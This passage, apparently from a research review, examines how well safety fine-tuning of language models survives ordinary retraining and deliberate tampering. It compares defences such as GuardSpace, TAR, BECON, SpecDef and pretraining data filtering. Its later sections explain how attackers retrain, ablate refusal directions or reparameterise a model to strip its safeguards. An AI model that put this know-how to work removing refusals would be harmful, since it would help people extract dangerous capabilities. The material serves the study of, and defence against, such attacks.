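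The method works on activations. It records the original model's activations on 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts and finds 32 main directions in each chosen layer, with extra weight on the difference between the two averages. During fine-tuning, it penalises changes in the activations along these directions:

Σ ‖F̂ ⊙ U(h − h₀)‖²

The rows of U are the 32 directions, h₀ and h are the original and current activations, F̂ contains a weight for each direction, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The sum runs over layers. The method updates F̂ every 50 steps and strengthens the whole penalty when its gradient conflicts with the new task's gradient.

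This is a limited test of re-estimation because U stays fixed. The published settings give about 190 training steps, so F̂ changes three times. The strength changes nine times, by at most 2.5% each time, so it can rise by at most about a quarter.

Hossain and colleagues call F̂ an estimate of Fisher information, but they compute it from the average squared activation along each direction, without gradients, so their work also does not test stiffness. A direction with large activations would get a high weight even if no later layer used it and its true Fisher value were therefore zero. *AlignGuard-LoRA* is closer to EWC because it applies an empirical Fisher matrix to the weight changes, with a penalty of λ‖F^(1/2)ΔW‖² on the part of the change it identifies as critical for alignment.

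The drop to 0% in Granite Guardian was probably not a selective loss of refusal. The refusal test looked for keywords in replies to 20 prompts. After unprotected fine-tuning, every reply was ambiguous, neither refusing nor complying with the harmful request. The average activations on harmful and harmless prompts were identical, and their similarity to the original activations was zero. Both results would occur if the recorded activations were zero for every prompt, so a numerical failure is a possible cause.

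That would also undermine one of their explanations. They report that 77% of the change in activations was inside the safety subspace, and argue that fine-tuning affects concentrated safety directions especially strongly. If the final activations were zero, the 77% would just be the share of the original activations that lay in that subspace.

Results for the other two models are mixed. LlamaGuard's refusal rate rose from 5% to 15% after unprotected fine-tuning, perhaps because counting refusals by keyword works poorly for a model that labels requests. The evidence from WildGuard is better and comes from four benchmarks. Its attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% without protection and was 3.6% with it, lower than before fine-tuning. However, Hossain and colleagues give no scores for the new task or for false alarms on harmless requests. Their tables also don't compare F̂ with equal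 weights, so they don't show whether the weighting helped.

### The cost to the new task

Another objection is that refusal and useful learning may share directions, so protecting them could slow learning. A defence can also look effective because the model learned little, so safety scores need to be read alongside task scores.

Qwen-2-7B shows how much this matters. In the GuardSpace tests, its maths accuracy was 49.0% before fine-tuning and 66.4% after plain LoRA training with 10% harmful data. The defences kept very different shares of that gain:

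| Method | Unsafe replies | Maths accuracy | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 30.0% | 66.4% | 100% |
| Safe LoRA | 10.4% | 50.4% | 8% |
| AsFT | 7.2% | 63.4% | 83% |
| GuardSpace | 3.2% | 65.4% | 94% |

Safe LoRA protected refusal here but removed nearly everything the model had learned from fine-tuning. This is consistent with Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that the leading directions of the alignment update also contribute to useful learning. On Gemma-2, plain fine-tuning lowered maths accuracy from 77.2% to 69.8%, and GuardSpace lowered it to 70.2%. Safe LoRA scored 77.0%, probably because it undid most of the training.

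DER and A-GEM each lowered the maths score by between two and three points from the unprotected model's 24.8%, a loss of about a tenth of the correct answers.

### Concentration, sensitivity and separability

These defences provide the most evidence on whether refusal can be separated from other abilities. With GuardSpace, Qwen kept almost all of its gain in maths and gave few unsafe replies, so it could learn maths without much disturbance to refusal. But GuardSpace preserves everything a layer does on harmful prompts, including ordinary language processing, so its success does not show which directions, if any, serve refusal alone.

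The evidence that refusal depends on only a few directions is weaker. Blocking a single input pattern in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix freezes 4,096 weight directions, so GuardSpace would work even if refusal depended on a great many. AsFT penalises changes along nearly all directions. A-GEM is more suggestive because it blocks only one direction at a time, but it could have blocked many different ones over about 3,000 steps of maths training. A better test would protect only the k stiffest directions and increase k until refusal survived, with k random directions as a control.

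Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) should work better than an equal penalty on changes to every weight if a few weights matter much more than the rest. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that it did for digit recognition, but Alssum and colleagues did not make this comparison for refusal. EWC did poorly on maths, but its diagonal penalty can miss stiff directions, so this result is not good evidence against them.

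Maths problems, film reviews and news articles also have little in common with dangerous requests. Legitimate and dangerous requests would probably be harder to separate in a model for chemists or security researchers, whose legitimate questions use much of the same vocabulary. A null space built from harmful prompts might then block many of the inputs that the new task needs.

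## Resisting deliberate removal of safeguards

The defences in the previous section work only if the person training the model uses them, and someone who wants to remove its refusals won't. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the developer, who can't recall those copies, has to build any resistance into the weights before release.

### What each claim predicts for an attacker

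Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests 99.9% of the time, or with log-odds of about 7. If moving the weights one unit along the steepest direction lowers the log-odds by 0.5, and this rate stays constant, an attacker has to move them 14 units to reach even odds of refusal. If the model were twice as sensitive, 7 units would be enough.

Separability determines how much general ability the attacker loses by removing refusal. If general text has a curvature of 0.0001 along the same direction, moving 14 units changes the model's general output by about 0.01 nats, which few users would notice. With a curvature of 0.1, the formula gives about 10 nats, and although it is unreliable for so large a change, the model would probably be badly damaged. Separability helps a developer protect refusal during ordinary fine-tuning, but it is a weakness against a deliberate attacker. Refusal would be better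 protected from such an attacker if it were tied to abilities the attacker wants to keep.

If a behaviour is concentrated in a few directions, that mostly helps someone who removes the behaviour manually, by finding a direction and deleting it. Retraining depends less on this concentration, because the gradient combines all the relevant directions automatically.

The evidence so far suggests that refusal is easy to remove, since deleting a small set of weights can break it and ordinary fine-tuning can weaken it by accident.

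### Suppressing a behaviour and removing the knowledge behind it

A model trained to refuse usually still has the knowledge it withholds, so an attacker only has to undo the refusal. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, which describes fine-tuning as learning a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. If the model never learned the material, the attacker has to obtain it and teach it to the model.

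Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, propose a way to test whether a safeguard has removed a model's knowledge of a forbidden subject or only suppressed it. They retrain the model on data that contains nothing about that subject. If the model's ability in the subject returns, it must have kept the knowledge.

Removal is useful for fewer behaviours than suppression. It can delete knowledge that refusals are meant to withhold, but deleting facts would not make a model honest or stop it from flattering users. For those behaviours, the developer can only try to make the training hard to undo.

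### Training against simulated attacks

The first prominent attempt to do this in language models was TAR, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. It then repeatedly simulates a short fine-tuning attack, measures how safe the attacked model is, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack does less damage. The objective is to minimise

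λ₁ · E[L_safety(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

where θ is the set of weights to be released, the average E is over many simulated attacks, and L_retain penalises changes to the model's behaviour and activations on harmless text. Computing exactly how each attack depends on θ would be expensive, so TAR treats the attack's weight change as a constant. This ignores the effect of curvature on the attack's path.

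TAR's success depended heavily on the choice of safety loss. When the goal was to maximise the attacker's training loss, that loss rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then came back down. Maximising the uncertainty of the attacked model's predictions worked throughout the simulated attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR mainly on knowledge, using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the biology questions, where guessing scores 25%, and on general knowledge. RMU is an earlier method for removing knowledge from a model.

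| Defence | General knowledge | Biology before attack | Biology after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

TAR resisted most of the 26 attacks, but the model lost about 30% of its advantage over guessing on general knowledge. TAR was much less effective at protecting refusal. After attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on average with TAR, compared with 72.5% with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation rating from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

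The average over attacks also overstates how well the defence works, because an attacker needs only one successful attack. If 25 attacks leave a model at 25% and one raises it to 70%, the average is still under 27%.

### What happened when the test changed

Qi and colleagues used the original code to rerun three attacks on the released TAR model, five times each with different random seeds (the numbers that set the chance elements of training). The best run of each attack raised accuracy on the biology questions above 60%, close to the undefended model's accuracy. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely.

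The attacks also succeeded more consistently when run with standard training software or, in one case, with slightly different training settings. Qi and colleagues raised the accuracy of TAR's first released version from about 25% to over 45% without retraining, by putting the questions in the model's usual chat format and reading its full replies. The second version fixed this weakness but was overcautious about harmless biology.

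TAR also failed the test for removal, because accuracy on the dangerous subject largely recovered after training on harmless data that TAR was not meant to make the model forget. Similarly, training on 100 harmless examples largely restored the harmful answers of a model defended with RepNoise, which pushes activations on harmful examples towards random noise.

Qi and colleagues found that TAR appeared strong partly because the gradients became so large at the start of an attack that the first few updates seem to have damaged the model. Attacks that avoided this early instability succeeded reliably. TAR may therefore have worked partly by creating a region where training is difficult, which later defences are designed to do.

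### Slowing retraining with curvature

Gradient descent has to suit its step size to the steepest direction. On a quadratic loss whose curvatures range from λ_min to λ_max, it diverges if the step size is above 2/λ_max. With a step size of 1/λ_max, each step multiplies the remaining distance along the flattest direction by

1 − 1/κ, where κ = λ_max/λ_min

This ratio, κ, is the condition number. Cutting the distance to a hundredth of its starting value takes 44 steps when κ is 10 and about 46,000 when κ is 10,000. For large κ, the number of steps is roughly proportional to κ.

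*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses the condition number to define an immunised model. This number must be much higher for a harmful task and no higher for a harmless one, and the model must still perform well. The paper analyses an attacker who trains only a final linear layer on fixed features.

Suppose two features have curvatures of 100 and 1 on the harmful task, and 1 and 100 on the harmless one. Multiplying the first feature by 10 multiplies its curvature by 100. The condition number rises from 100 to 10,000 for the harmful task and falls from 100 to 1 for the harmless task. If both tasks had curvatures of 100 and 1, any rescaling would affect them equally. Immunisation therefore requires the two tasks to be separable in some sense, and Zheng and colleagues show that it depends on the angles between the main directions of the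 two datasets.

They tested the method on image classifiers trained on everyday objects, using car model recognition as a stand-in for a harmful task. In a ResNet18 network, the condition number for cars rose 2.4-fold, and accuracy on everyday objects fell from 68.2% to 62.4%. In a vision transformer, the condition number rose 7.9-fold, and accuracy on everyday objects increased slightly. If training time is proportional to the condition number, these increases would delay an attacker only modestly. The theory covers only linear models, and a real attacker could also train the other layers.

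### Why a high condition number is not enough

A high condition number slows training only if the attacker needs to move along the flat directions. For example, the loss ½(10,000x² + y²) has a condition number of 10,000. Starting from x = 0.1 and y = 1, one gradient descent step of size 1/10,000 sets x to zero and cuts the loss by 99%, from 50.5 to about 0.5. The attacker may not need to reduce it further.

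A defence that raises the condition number may well do little to protect refusal, because sloppy spectra already have very high condition numbers without any defence. If the change an attacker wants lies mostly along the stiff directions, raising the condition number further won't delay the attacker much.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) say in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that a high condition number is necessary but not sufficient for slow training. Their bounds on training speed also depend on the size of the gradients, so their method, BECON, raises the condition number and also searches for a plateau where a step of harmful training barely lowers the harmful loss.

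They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on maths problems mixed with 20% harmful data. Without protection, 23.9% of its replies to malicious prompts were harmful. Raising the condition number alone reduced this to 20.1%, the plateau alone to 10.4%, and the two together to 3.7%. Curvature contributed little by itself, but the comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of curvature and steepness. BECON estimates the highest and lowest curvatures from the squared lengths of gradients on small batches, so changing either estimate also changes how steep the loss is.

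Nguyen and colleagues then tested attackers who trained on harmful data only. The table gives the share of harmful replies as the attacker trained for longer, with the shortest attack as the unit:

| Length of attack | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.6% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 16.3% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 54.5% | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| 10 | 55.1% | 43.4% | 50.2% |
| 20 | 54.9% | 55.8% | 52.5% |

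BECON did best against short attacks and RepNoise against medium ones, but by the end all three models were about equally harmful. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it. BECON also lowered scores on two tests of general ability by about four points each.

### How an informed attacker can undo the slowdown

This protection depends on the optimiser and on the parameterisation, which is how the weights describe the model. The bound above is for plain gradient descent. A method that divides each step by the local curvature would reach the minimum of a quadratic loss in one step, whatever the condition number. Practical optimisers only approximate this, but they can do so well enough to defeat a defence.

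Two models can give identical outputs but have very different curvature, depending on how they are parameterised. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a defence called SpecDef, which enlarges the strongest components of a few weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. Scores on general tests change by at most about one point, but training becomes extremely difficult because steps small enough to be stable are too small to have any effect, and larger ones break the model.

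With SpecDef's multiplier set to 10,000, every attempt to retrain Llama-3.1-8B on the suppressed biology knowledge broke the model. Reliably stopping the model from learning to answer harmful requests took a much larger multiplier, and a million was enough in all the tests. Optimisers that adjust for curvature easily undid earlier defences, but they did not undo SpecDef at high multipliers. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, so nobody else can adapt the model in the usual way.

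If the developer can change the curvature without changing the outputs, so can the attacker. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who understands the defence can restore fast training by using a larger model, and that the size needed grows only with the logarithm of the multiplier. In a test on a 360-million-parameter model, undoing a multiplier of 100,000 took about four times as many parameters as the defended model had, and undoing one of 10 million took about ten times as many. Even then, training needed less than 10 gigabytes of memory, and each step took about three times as long.

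The proof covers defences that make the curvature very high, under standard assumptions about the network. Rosati and colleagues argue that flattening the loss is even easier to defeat, partly because a flat loss allows larger steps. They still think such defences are useful when nobody is attacking, for example to stop a developer from accidentally removing refusals. Protection against a determined attacker has to meet a different standard, which Qi and colleagues compare to the rating of safes. One common certificate means only that a safe will withstand an expert with ordinary tools for 15 minutes.

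### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of hidden knowledge by filtering texts related to dangerous biology out of the training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The filter first searched each document for terms from a list. The strong version removed every document containing at least two of them, which was 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for a final training phase. In the weaker version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase, and the filter removed only 5.0% of that phase's documents. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

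The filtered models knew much less of the dangerous material, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining could resist.

That is still a small fraction of the effort of building the model, since 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of the training data. According to the forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, the 10,000 steps probably cost about $200. Each step would cost more for a larger model, but the post reports no known rigorous study of how the number of steps changes with model size.

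Rosati and colleagues got a much less favourable result when they retested the strongly filtered model. In their fastest attack, its accuracy on the biology questions rose from 41% to 62% in about 126 steps. The two results don't necessarily conflict. O'Brien and colleagues had trained their unfiltered model only until it scored about 50% on this test, so the attacked model ended up scoring higher than the unfiltered one. The same attack raised an undefended Llama model from 48% to over 60%, so the attack seems to have taught new material as well as recovering what a safeguard had hidden. Filtering can't stop a model from learning, and how long its protection lasts depends heavily on the attacker's training data.

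Filtered models can also use dangerous information that someone supplies in the prompt, for example through a search tool. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's activations on harmful text, helped prevent this. But no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with information in the prompt.

Filtering works for biology because the relevant knowledge is in a recognisable set of documents. It would be harder to apply to skills such as persuasion or programming, which a model learns from all kinds of text and needs for legitimate work.

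### Where tamper resistance stands in 2026

In *TamperBench*, the broadest recent comparison, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, searching for the most effective settings for each combination. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a difficult knowledge test, because a model can score as harmful even when it has lost much of its ability. Qwen3-8B, for example, reached its highest harmfulness score only after its accuracy had dropped from 59% to 18%.

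Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, with its highest score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. TAR lowered the highest score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but before any attack the defended model's accuracy on the knowledge test was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format.

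Some defences helped against weaker attackers. When Hossain and colleagues limited the length of the attack and the share of harmful data, a well-tuned version of the Booster defence cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, all the tuned defences left scores of 0.82 or higher. Preliminary tests suggest that larger models are no better protected, since Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and the 8B version 0.83 under the same kind of attack.

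A single score taken after an attack doesn't show how long the safeguard lasted. *TamperTest* therefore describes a second benchmark, which measures safety and ability throughout the retraining and combines them into one number. This should help distinguish a defence that delays an attacker from one that does nothing.

Developers publish little about how well their models resist deliberate removal of safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found no tampering evaluations in the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models, and adds that it is unclear whether developers can make models resistant enough to meaningfully hinder misuse. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about developers' public disclosures. Some developers may run such tests privately.

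### Would spreading refusal over more directions help?

Varying how refusals begin seems to make refusal less concentrated in a single direction, so ablating one direction removes fewer refusals. How much this would help against retraining depends on how the directions combine.

If the effects of several directions on refusal add up, removing one should help an attacker very little. Suppose 16 perpendicular directions contribute equally to refusal log-odds of 7. Removing one leaves about 6.6, and the model still refuses 99.9% of the time. If there were only one direction, removing it would bring the log-odds to zero and the refusal rate to 50%. Spreading the effect over more directions doesn't make retraining harder, because retraining moves along all of them at once. As long as the gradient has the same total length, the attacker still has to move the weights 14 units.

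Redundancy would help more. Suppose the model keeps refusing as long as any one of 16 separate mechanisms works, and disabling each takes a move of 14 units in its own direction. The attacker then has to move 14 × √16 = 56 units, four times as far. If general text has a curvature of 0.0001 in each direction, the side effects rise 16-fold, from 0.01 to 0.16 nats. This is a real improvement, but the attack could still take few steps. Rosati and colleagues removed an undefended safeguard from one small model in ten steps, so an attack four times as long might take only 40.

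The available tests also suggest that resistance to one kind of removal doesn't carry over to the other. One TamperBench model had a defence called ReFAT, which trains a model against simulated ablation of refusal, but retraining still broke the defence. Conversely, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that methods without retraining raised attack success from under 10% to between 16% and 97% on models built to withstand fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* therefore argues that resistance to retraining is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance.

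Spreading refusal across more directions is therefore worth trying against ablation, because an attacker would have to find and remove more of them. It would probably delay an attacker who retrains the model only modestly, and only if the refusal mechanisms were redundant. No published experiment seems to have given one model several independent refusal mechanisms and measured how many more training steps an attacker needs to remove them. For stronger protection, removing refusal would also have to damage abilities the attacker wants, and nobody has yet shown how to arrange that without making the model worse for everyone else.
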